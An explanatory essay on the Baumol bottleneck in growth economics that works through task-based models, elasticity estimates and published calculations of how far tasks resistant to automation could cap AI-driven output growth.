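# The Baumol bottleneck: can tasks that resist automation cap AI-driven growth?

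## What is the Baumol bottleneck argument?

The Baumol bottleneck argument, which comes from growth economics, says that work that is hard to automate can limit how much automation raises an economy's output. Making almost anything takes many kinds of work. If machines become very good at most but not all of them, the ones that stay slow can limit how fast total output grows. The argument is named after William Baumol, an American economist who described the mechanism in the 1960s to explain problems in schools, orchestras and city budgets. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to artificial intelligence in 2017, and it is now a common reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth.

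### Fast sectors and slow sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises year after year, such as manufacturing, and activities where it rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role labour plays. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into making it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching or live music, the hours are more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce it.

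Wages in the two kinds of activity rise roughly together, because workers can change jobs. The factory's extra output pays for the higher wage, but the school has no extra output, so the cost of a lesson rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease. If buyers can do without the slow sector's product, it shrinks to a luxury trade, as hand-worked furniture did. If they insist on having both products in the old proportions, more and more of the workforce has to move into the slow sector, and growth of total output falls towards zero.

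Baumol's formula for the growth rate in the fixed-proportions case is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time in years and K is the starting ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. With r at 2% and the workforce split evenly at the start, growth begins at 1% a year and falls to 0.54% after fifty years and 0.24% after a hundred.

Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the idea on US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Prices in the stagnant sectors clearly rose relative to the rest, as Baumol predicted, but their relative output fell. Buyers economised on what had become more expensive, so fixed proportions are best read as a limiting case.

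Farming shows the same process in a sector with fast productivity growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) find that total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and machinery, grew 3.3% a year in US agriculture between 1950 and 2021, against 1.2% in private business as a whole. Over seven decades, that compounds to roughly a tenfold gain in farming and a little more than a doubling in private business as a whole. Food got cheap, but people did not eat ten times as much, so agriculture's share of GDP has been falling towards zero. A further 3% productivity gain in farming now adds very little to total output.

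Computing is the more striking case. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that the device in his pocket has 100 million times as many transistors as were available in the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since the nineteenth century. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years and has since dropped to 3.0%. The share fell even though people use vastly more computing than they did in 2000.

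But Jones himself gives another possible explanation for the flat growth line. Electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, in which case computing did a great deal that the statistics do not show. The falling income share is better evidence for the Baumol effect because it directly concerns spending.

### An example with two tasks

Economists make the mechanism exact by splitting production into tasks. A task is a unit of work that output requires, whether a person or a machine does it. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take two equally weighted tasks, in amounts X₁ and X₂, with σ = 1/2. Output is then

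Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

Each task starts at one unit, so Y = 1. A machine then takes over task 1 and does more and more of it, while task 2 stays at one unit and no workers move to it from task 1. The last column gives output for the same quantities when σ = 1, where Y = √(X₁X₂).

| Amount of task 1 | Output, σ = 1/2 | Task 1's share of spending, σ = 1/2 | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
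| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% | 31.6 |
| without limit | 2 | 0% | without limit |

The first tenfold increase nearly doubles output. The next hundredfold increase adds about a tenth. No amount of task 1 gets output past 2.

Task 1's share of spending collapses because its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises. With ten times as much of task 1 as of task 2, a unit of task 1 is worth a hundredth of a unit of task 2, so total spending on task 1 is a tenth as large as spending on task 2. This share is also task 1's weight in growth. At X₁ = 10, another 1% of task 1 raises output by 0.09%. At X₁ = 1,000, it raises output by 0.001%. When σ is 1, the fall in price exactly offsets the rise in quantity, so task 1 keeps half of all spending however plentiful it becomes, and output has no ceiling.

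In this literature, a task is essential if output stays finite no matter how much of the other tasks is done. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links when they limit total output. The idea draws partly on Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of development, and the usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts, from Jones's essay, how cold made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle and their failure destroyed the whole craft. Many papers use the substitution parameter ρ = (σ − 1)/σ instead of σ. It is negative whenever σ is below 1, and it equals −1 in the numerical example, where σ = 0.5. Most estimates put σ for real economies below 1, though they differ considerably on how far below.

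People can become much better off in such a model even as growth fades. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, illustrates this with an economy that produces only houses and computer code. As code gets ever cheaper, its share of spending and measured growth both go to zero, yet the gain along the way can be worth as much as a huge increase in income. Coey also objects that σ can change. When one product becomes nearly free, inventors have a strong incentive to find ways of using it in place of the expensive one. Recorded music became a substitute for live concerts in this way, as Baumol had already conceded. The objection is strong over long periods, and it means that a ceiling computed from today's σ applies only while σ stays the same.

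### Automation as a spreading share of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least two centuries. They needed a model that fits that history, and an earlier one by the economist Joseph Zeira did not. In Zeira's model, σ = 1 and output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general technology and α is both the share of tasks that machines do and capital's share of income. Raising α from one third to two thirds would double the growth rate. But machines took over a great deal of work during the twentieth century while growth and capital's share both stayed roughly stable.

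Their own model puts σ below 1. Imagine tasks numbered continuously from 0 to 1, with Xᵢ the amount of task i. Output is

Y = A(∫₀¹ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

This is the two-task formula stretched over a continuum, a form that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. A stands for general technology. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks, one unit of capital producing one unit of the task. People do the remaining fraction, f = 1 − β, also one for one. Capital K is an accumulable input: society can invest part of its output and have more of it next year. Labour L is fixed. Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labour over the others, so each automated task gets K/β and each remaining one gets L/(1 − β). Output becomes

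Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, a rise in β acts like an improvement in labour rather than in capital. It also dilutes capital, since the same stock of machines has to cover more tasks. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that each time the unautomated share halves, the number of people working on each remaining task doubles, and those tasks are the scarce ones. Automating more tasks raises output only while there is more capital per automated task than labour per unautomated task. Otherwise firms would have no reason to use machines for the new tasks.

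The split of income between capital and labour follows from the same equation:

capital's share / labour's share = (β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Two forces move capital's share of income in opposite directions. Automating more tasks raises β and with it capital's share. Accumulating more machines raises K/L, which lowers capital's share because ρ is negative. Automated goods become so cheap that spending on them falls even as their quantity grows. With σ = 1/2 again, half the tasks automated and two units of capital per unit of labour, capital earns one third of income. Doubling the capital stock lowers that share to one fifth, and automation has to spread from 50% of tasks to about 59% to bring it back to one third. Aghion and colleagues call this a race and do not claim to know which force will prevail. The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds, and they think economists don't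 know enough to settle that assumption.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks every year and nothing else improves, so that A stays constant, the unautomated share of tasks shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. A fixed number of workers concentrates on this shrinking set of tasks, so their effective labour grows at the constant rate θ/(1 − σ). The economy then behaves like the textbook one with steadily improving labour, and settles into constant growth with a constant capital share of income.

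With σ = 1/2 and θ = 1%, growth settles at 2% a year. About 37% of tasks still need people after a century, and 5% after three centuries. If the economy invests 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the capital stock settles at three times annual output and capital's share of income at one third. A simulation by Aghion and colleagues gives a similar result, with capital's share starting at zero and levelling off at about a third as the automated fraction of tasks climbs towards 100%. Labour keeps about two thirds of income even as its share of tasks shrinks towards zero, because the tasks it still does are essential and the automated ones are cheap.

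A footnote in the chapter, credited to Pascual Restrepo, adds that constant growth with a bounded capital share requires automation not to be too fast relative to investment. If it is too fast, capital's share goes to 100% and labour stops mattering for growth, which then depends only on how quickly the economy can build machines out of its own output. In the example, this happens when θ is above 8%, and growth settles at 16% a year, the investment rate minus the rate of wear. The exact figures depend on the convention that one machine does one unit of a task, but the need for capital to keep up with automation does not.

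The requirement that A stay constant is a serious limitation, as the authors acknowledge, because it means that machines spread but never get better. When general technology improves as well, the balance usually breaks. In one of their simulations, A grows 2% a year and automation proceeds at the pace that holds capital's share constant, and GDP growth speeds up decade after decade. In another, thirty-year bursts of automation alternate with thirty-year pauses, which produces a period of high capital share and slow growth rather like the recent one in the United States. Different parameters could produce a wide range of paths. The model shows that near-complete automation and unremarkable growth can coexist, but not that they will.

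### When output could become infinite

Writers on AI and growth use two terms for dramatic outcomes, "explosive growth" and "singularity". Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At that pace the world economy doubles in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also require world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. A singularity is more extreme, with output becoming infinite in finite time. Growth of 30% a year forever would be explosive but would never produce a singularity. Aghion and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite on every date. In their model,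 automating all goods production has this effect if technology keeps improving.

No real economy will produce infinite output, so the singularity is best treated as a test of whether anything in a model limits growth. When σ is below 1 and a lasting share of tasks stays unautomated, those tasks limit growth. If K grows without limit in the output equation, the capital term shrinks to zero because ρ is negative. Output therefore approaches, but never exceeds, a finite ceiling set by A, the number of workers and the unautomated share. Automating a few more tasks and then stopping raises this ceiling once. Growth is faster while output climbs, but the long-run rate doesn't change, which economists call a level effect.

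When σ = 1, the ceiling disappears, and partial automation can be enough to make output infinite in finite time. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which this happens with machines doing only half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, provided that new ideas raise productivity strongly enough. Models with σ just under 1 and σ equal to 1 can therefore produce similar results for a long time but eventually diverge completely.

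The ceiling is fixed only for a given level of A. If machines took over all of research, A itself might grow faster and faster, and people's output in the remaining tasks would rise with it. A finite ceiling also leaves room for explosive growth. If the ceiling is high, growth could stay above 30% for years before output reaches it, and the ceiling keeps rising as long as the unautomated share keeps shrinking. Aghion, Jones and Jones proved that output stays finite if tasks substitute poorly for one another and some of them stay with people whose productivity stays finite. Their proof does not establish that either condition will hold, or when the remaining tasks would begin to constrain output.

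## How much could output rise before the remaining tasks stop it?

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at every task except a share f, which people still do. Output then has a ceiling that depends on f, on σ, and on whether the people and equipment that used to do the automated tasks can help with the remaining ones.

### The ceiling, with and without movement

At the start every task gets the same amount of input, x, and the CES formula Y = A(∫Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ) reduces to Y = Ax. Now let the amount of each automated task go to infinity. Since ρ is negative, Xᵢ^ρ goes to zero for all of them and they drop out of the formula. What remains is a share f of tasks, still at x each, so Y = A(f·x^ρ)^(1/ρ) = Ax·f^(1/ρ). Written with σ, output has risen by a factor of

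(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

This assumes that the remaining tasks get no extra input. But infinitely productive machines tie up almost no workers or equipment, so everything the economy has could go into the remaining tasks. Each of them would then get x/f instead of x. That raises output by a further factor of 1/f, for a total of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The table gives output at the ceiling as a multiple of its starting level.

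| σ | f = 0.5, inputs stay | f = 0.5, inputs move | f = 0.1, inputs stay | f = 0.1, inputs move | f = 0.05, inputs stay | f = 0.05, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 8,000 |

Letting workers move between tasks multiplies the result by 1/f for any value of σ, so when σ is low, this movement accounts for most of the possible gain. In the extreme case, σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, as in the economy of houses and code in Coey (2025). Half the workforce starts in each sector, coders move into housebuilding as code gets cheaper, and output eventually doubles. If the coders could not move, output would not rise.

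### Where the published figures come from

Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain arises because writers assume different cells of this table. Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2017 model, reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth. Davidson replied that first-rate cognitive labour is scarce, so income could rise a great deal before Baumol effects began. Jones objected that there is no such delay, because prices fall as soon as quantities rise. He wrote that with "the usual bottleneck parameter", income per person would rise by only 50% even if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity. Davidson redid the calculation with ρ = −1/2 (σ = 2/3) and got a fourfold increase.

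Jones did not state his value of σ. If inputs stay in their current tasks, a 50% gain from f = 0.5 implies a σ of about 0.37. If inputs move freely, output at least doubles whatever the value of σ, so a 50% gain is impossible. Davidson's fourfold figure also keeps inputs in their current tasks, so the two answers differ only because of σ. Jones is right that the Baumol effect starts at once, but that doesn't determine how much income rises before the remaining tasks stop it.

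Erdil and Besiroglu get a much bigger number. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1 (σ = 1/2), they find that output rises 100-fold if a fixed stock of inputs can move to whichever tasks need it. If the inputs couldn't move, output would rise tenfold. They add that a ρ below −2 (σ below 1/3) would block massive increases, though such values are perhaps outside the plausible range. Their formula doesn't really support the claim that these values would block massive increases. With f = 0.1, it still gives a 32-fold increase at σ = 1/3 and never gives less than tenfold, so a low σ blocks large gains only if the inputs can't move.

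They acknowledge that the argument has weaknesses, including its assumption of infinite productivity. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each automated task, they note, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, which is fewer than the US labour force. With σ = 1/2, f = 0.1 and free movement, making the automated tasks ten times as productive raises output 6.8-fold. A hundredfold improvement raises it 28-fold and a thousandfold improvement 61-fold, still well below the 100-fold rise that infinite productivity would give.

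Another weakness is that, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, there is no good information about the value of f, and nothing in the argument requires it to be below 25%. At 25%, with σ = 1/2 and free movement, output increases 16-fold. They consider this argument for explosive growth weaker than their others, and useful mainly because it does not depend on AI doing everything.

In slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Charles Jones made the pessimistic version of the point, that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. That leaves 3 of the 20 links, so f = 0.15. At σ = 0.3, output a little more than doubles if workers stay put, which is close to modest, but it rises 15-fold if everything moves to the remaining tasks.

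### Infinite software and infinite cognitive work

Because spending is easier to measure than the number of tasks, Jones and Tonetti rewrite the ceiling formula in terms of spending. If a set of tasks now accounts for a share s of GDP, making those tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). For small s, this is a gain of about s × σ/(1−σ), so at σ = 1/2 the percentage gain is about equal to the tasks' share of GDP.

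Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, about 2% at σ = 1/2, and 6% at σ = 3/4. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and the paper also assumes that half of that, a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that AI could take over. If all of that work became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3 by the paper's figure (the formula gives 19%). It would rise by 50% at σ = 1/2 and more than triple at σ = 3/4.

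Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Charles Jones's 2026 essay, in which cognitive labour is half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives 19% when σ = 0.2. The gain is about the same as in the other exercise, despite the larger cognitive share, because σ is lower.

These calculations hold the output of all other tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti state this assumption ("assuming no other changes"), but it is a big one. The 18% figure assumes that the half of the workforce replaced by machines does no work afterwards.

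Suppose instead that they all take up the remaining labour tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Labour in those tasks doubles, while the tasks that existing machines do stay as they were. With σ = 0.3, ρ is −7/3, and output relative to its starting level is

[1/3 + (1/3) × 2^(−7/3)]^(−3/7) ≈ 1.48

The gain is now about 48% instead of 19%. Jones and Tonetti do not report this case, but it follows from their formula and spending shares. If the newcomers are half as productive as the people they join, the gain is about 39%.

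By this point, existing machinery has become one of the scarce inputs, but unlike labour, it can be built up through investment. If investment raises the stock of machines in proportion to output, as it does over the long run in many growth models, output ends up at 2.7 times its starting level. The 18% figure best describes the effect of a sudden change before anyone has adjusted to it.

### Can the freed workers move?

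The prices of the remaining tasks would rise, and higher pay would draw people towards them. Farm machinery is a large precedent, having replaced the vast majority of jobs in the economy while labour continued to thrive, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

Some of the movement happens within jobs. In the model from Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), each worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest. Labour income can rise because automation makes the remaining bottlenecks more valuable. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies the same reasoning to a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

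Moving between occupations is harder. A software engineer might need years of retraining to work as an electrician. EIG's essay also describes work by Autor and Thompson on how automation changes the expertise the remaining tasks require. If they require less, more people can do them, and employment may rise while wages fall, but if they require more, the freed workers may not qualify. Erdil and Besiroglu's version is more demanding still, because all inputs have to move, and some equipment, such as a welding robot, is of little use in sectors like early education.

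Even so, the assumption that workers never move between tasks is hard to defend over decades, and Jones and Tonetti do not make it in their own growth model. In that model, one of the main ways automation raises output is by concentrating a given workforce on fewer tasks. For a future in which 5% of tasks never become automatable, though, they give the gain as 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. That formula leaves out the movement of workers, which would raise the gain to 72-fold.

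Neither 3.6 nor 72 is a good estimate of the rise from today's level, because the formula starts from an economy in which workers and machines are spread evenly over all tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023 and that labour earned 58% of income. If people are spread evenly over the other 19% of tasks, the final 5% now account for about 15% of spending. Infinite productivity in all other tasks would then raise output 2.2-fold. Moving the whole workforce to the final 5% would put 3.8 times as many people on each of those tasks, and the two effects together would raise output about 8.5-fold. This figure is rough, because Jones and Tonetti obtained their estimate of automation by querying a language model, but it is more relevant to the future than either of the earlier ones.

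More of a scarce task can get done without adding people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, and better machines at other tasks don't make the person any faster. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people often use AI to help with work they still do themselves. If AI doubled what each worker gets done in the remaining tasks, the ceiling would double too.

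### What is known about σ

Neither side has a direct estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, so both start from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke that finds a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. With f = 0.1 and no movement, the ceiling is 6.6 times initial output at the bottom of that range and about five million times at the top. The upper figure mainly reflects the assumption of infinite productivity, which Erdil and Besiroglu warn breaks down when ρ is close to zero. Even the part of the range where that assumption is reasonable is consistent with almost any conclusion about how far output could rise.

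Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They cite estimates of the capital-labour elasticity from a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, which argues for a mean of 0.3, from Oberfield and Raval in 2021 (0.5 to 0.7), and from Young in 2025 (about 0.4 to 0.5). The last two are higher than the baseline, but Jones and Tonetti argue that any capital-labour elasticity is an upper bound on σ. When machines become cheaper relative to workers, firms use more machines in tasks that are already automated, and they also automate some tasks that people used to do. A capital-labour elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so the two would be equal only if the set of automated tasks never changed.

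This is a good argument, and it weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's case for ruling out a ρ below −2. They ruled it out because it would make tasks stronger complements than capital and labour appear to be, but in Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks should be. The argument gives only an upper bound on σ, however, so 0.3 is more a judgement than a measurement. The falling share of income that goes to computers supports a σ below 1 but doesn't show whether it is 0.3 or 0.7.

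Jones and Tonetti's baseline elasticity (σ) has also changed. It was 0.3 in their March draft, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique from July, gives it as 0.2. With 5% of tasks left and no workers moving into them, that change alone lowers the ceiling from 3.6 times initial output to 2.1. Bayesian Investor thinks σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This follows from the formula only if f, the share of tasks that need people, reaches zero. With 1% of tasks left, σ at 0.2 and no workers moving, output only triples.

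Using capital and labour as a stand-in for tasks has a deeper problem. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) reviews models in which capital and each kind of worker have a comparative advantage in some tasks, which governs how easily one group of workers can replace another. In these models, the elasticity between two inputs depends heavily on which tasks each is good at, as well as on how the tasks combine. The elasticity may also not be constant. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that have a fixed training cost for each task, so AI's advantage over people depends on the scale at which a firm uses it. The model derives the elasticity between labour and AI instead of assuming a fixed number. Estimates from decades of ordinary machinery may therefore be a poor guide to AI, and they are only indirect evidence about σ in any case.

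If the usual capital-labour estimates are about right, σ between tasks is probably below 1/2, and the evidence doesn't seem to narrow it much further. In that range, whether workers are assumed to stay or move changes the answer at least as much as the choice of σ does.

### From a ceiling to a growth rate

A ceiling on output does not directly limit how fast output can grow before reaching it. Davidson discusses this in the objections appendix of his 2021 report, where he asks whether some essential task will resist automation and, if so, whether that would make explosive growth impossible.

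He thinks we can only speculate about whether such a task exists. Once most cognitive abilities are automated, a huge effort could go into automating the rest, or into rearranging work so that nobody needs the remaining task. He also notes that adding a new task to the model can only reduce output, which he considers a defect.

He is more definite about whether such a task would prevent explosive growth. If a fixed share of tasks can never be automated, growth cannot keep rising without limit, but it could still rise a lot for a time. His example is human carers. Care might eventually take up most of GDP, but before then there could be a period when it is still a small part of spending and the quantities of everything else grow extremely fast.

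Suppose care starts at 2% of spending, the amount of care never changes, and everything else grows 40% a year, with σ = 1/2. GDP grows 39% in the first year and more than 30% a year through the eighth, when output is more than eleven times its starting level and care takes 23% of spending. By the twentieth year, growth has fallen to about 2%, and output is close to its ceiling of 50 times the starting level. The 40% growth rate is an assumption. Davidson says that whether growth reaches 30% depends on how quickly the other tasks are automated, how fast the capital stock grows, how important the remaining task is, and how well people perform it to begin with.

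He also doesn't think the unautomated share has to stay fixed. Machines might take over half of the remaining tasks in one year, two thirds of what is left in the next, and three quarters in the year after that. Automation would never be complete, but growth could keep accelerating as long as the machines also kept improving.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* uses models like Davidson's and reaches a similar conclusion, that the slowest task sets the long-run growth rate but partial automation can still cause a temporary burst. Benjamin Jones moved some way towards this view in his exchange with Davidson. He called sustained growth of 30% a year very extreme, but said a limited period of it, "like a decade", seemed more plausible. A decade at that rate multiplies output almost 14-fold, so it is possible only if the remaining tasks allow output to rise at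 least that much.

If output grows 30% a year, a 100-fold rise takes about 17.5 years, a 3.6-fold rise about five years, and a 50% rise about a year and a half. A finite ceiling can therefore allow a burst of explosive growth, but if the ceiling is low, the burst will be short. Automation must also happen quickly. If the 100-fold rise took fifty years, growth would average less than 10% a year, and if the 3.6-fold rise took thirty years, it would average 4.4%. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that such long delays are possible.

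## How fast would growth rise as automation spreads?

As machines accumulate, each new one adds less to output because the number of people doing the other tasks stays the same. If machines could do every task, growth would no longer slow for this reason. More output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output.

### When machines can do everything

If all goods production is automated, output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. Output then grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that society invests, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. A is also the amount a machine produces in a year relative to its cost.

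Suppose technology improves by 2% a year (g), the economy invests 20% of its output (s), and 5% of capital wears out each year (δ). If A is 0.4, the ratio of output to capital at the start of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth is 5% a year. If machines earn back their cost in one year, so that A = 1, growth is 17%. Growth then keeps rising as technology improves and reaches 37% after 35 years.

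Aghion and colleagues get a stronger result when machines do all the research, even if people still make the goods. Technology then advances according to

dA/dt = K·A^φ

The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, output becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if we simplify by replacing capital K with technology A and set φ = 1, each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

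If φ is negative, growth slows as technology advances, and the evidence suggests that it is negative. Jones and Tonetti use φ = −2, based on a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, so automating research alone would not produce a singularity in this model. Aghion and colleagues suggest that human limits may explain part of the slowdown, because researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute. An AI might not have that problem. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, AI would not change what is left to discover.

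Automating goods production as well makes the condition much easier to meet. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as AK^β, where A is technology, K includes machines that replace workers, and β measures the returns to these accumulable inputs. They use an estimate from the same study by Bloom and colleagues that doubling research spending eventually raises technology by about 25% (2^0.32). If β is 0.68, doubling K raises output by about 60%, and the two effects together double output. If β is higher, doubling both research spending and K more than doubles output, and growth accelerates. If a second copy of every factory and worker would double production, β is 1 and the condition holds easily. The condition fails with a fixed human workforce and β at about one third.

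They also argue that explosive growth could happen without new ideas. At 2023 prices, they estimated that hardware matching a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then grow more than 30% a year by building such workers. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though falling hardware prices would make it more likely.

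### When research still needs people

If people must still do some of the research and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is below 1, researchers limit the growth of ideas just as workers limit output in goods production. A single round of automation then raises output but not its long-run growth rate, while continuing automation can sustain faster growth.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three quantities that determine how much AI speeds up a research field: the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at 90% of research tasks, σ = 1/2, and no researchers move into the other 10%. By the ceiling formula for goods, effective research would rise tenfold, so technology that was growing 1% a year would initially grow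 10%. But with φ = −2, each advance makes the next one harder. If research didn't increase further, technology would double in about 23 years, and its growth would by then have fallen to 1.25% a year.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another's tools. Better software speeds up research on hardware, for example, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that this result still holds with bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. That condition is important because past automation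 was slow.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti measure how automation affected US growth with a task model in which machines and people improve at different rates. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. In their accounting,

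productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth is all productivity growth that doesn't come from automation, including people getting better at their tasks. Productivity in private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in that sector improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year.

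They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Because of the Baumol effect, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of reaching 42%, and better machines would have added almost nothing. At least 87% of productivity growth to 2023 would have disappeared, though only 28% in agriculture. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated 20% of growth in computers and 50% in software and retail.

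The calculation requires the share of tasks that machines did in each period, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more tasks for each sector and estimate how automated each task was at roughly ten-year intervals. Across private business, the estimated automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

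The headline result depends heavily on the automation rate. When Jones and Tonetti halve it, the estimated minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the limit on baseline growth rises to 1.1%, almost all of the growth to be explained. They don't report the lost-growth figure for this case, but their formula implies a minimum loss of no more than about 3%. At half the rate, machines would have done 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. It is hard to be confident that a language model can distinguish those two histories. They plan to repeat the queries many times, which would test the answers' consistency but not their accuracy.

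Changing σ matters less. At σ = 0.1, the minimum loss is still 57%. The estimates have changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. In their abstract that month, machines had an advantage of at least 5 points a year across sectors, compared with at least 3 in March.

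### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project future growth. Part of output pays for new ideas, which improve machines a lot and people very little, so automation spreads and output rises further. Both of their March simulations use σ = 0.3 and assume that people's productivity at their tasks grows by 0.5% a year.

If AI continues past patterns, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage measured for private business. Annual growth in income per person then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income is 13% higher in 2060 than with constant growth. If the whole economy automates like the computer sector, where the advantage is 9.5 points, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Because this second simulation starts in 2020 at about twice the actual growth rate,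 it is better evidence of how long an acceleration would take than of when it would happen.

Each simulation has three versions, which differ in how automation ends:

- If people must always do 3% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.
- If the unautomated share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, capital's share stays at about 36%. Growth keeps rising for a long time, and whether it explodes depends on how strong the feedback from new ideas is.
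- If machines eventually do everything, capital's share reaches 100% and growth explodes.

In the slow simulation, these versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years, because they differ only in what happens to the last few tasks, which the economy takes a long time to reach. With 19% of tasks unautomated in 2023 and machines taking over 1.7% of the remainder each year, the unautomated share would take about 109 years to fall to 3%. The simulated automation rate rises over time, so the share would reach 3% sooner than that. We therefore could not tell from the growth figures of the next few decades whether some tasks will always need people.

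For the version in which the unautomated share only approaches zero, Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in a number they call Φ. Roughly, it is how much productivity growth the economy gets from each 1% of growth in total output:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the improvement in people, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the fast simulation, x is about 4% and Φ is about 2.

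In the slow simulation, Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold, and growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. Halving the automation rate in the same formula lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%. The forecast therefore depends on the ChatGPT estimates as much as the history does.

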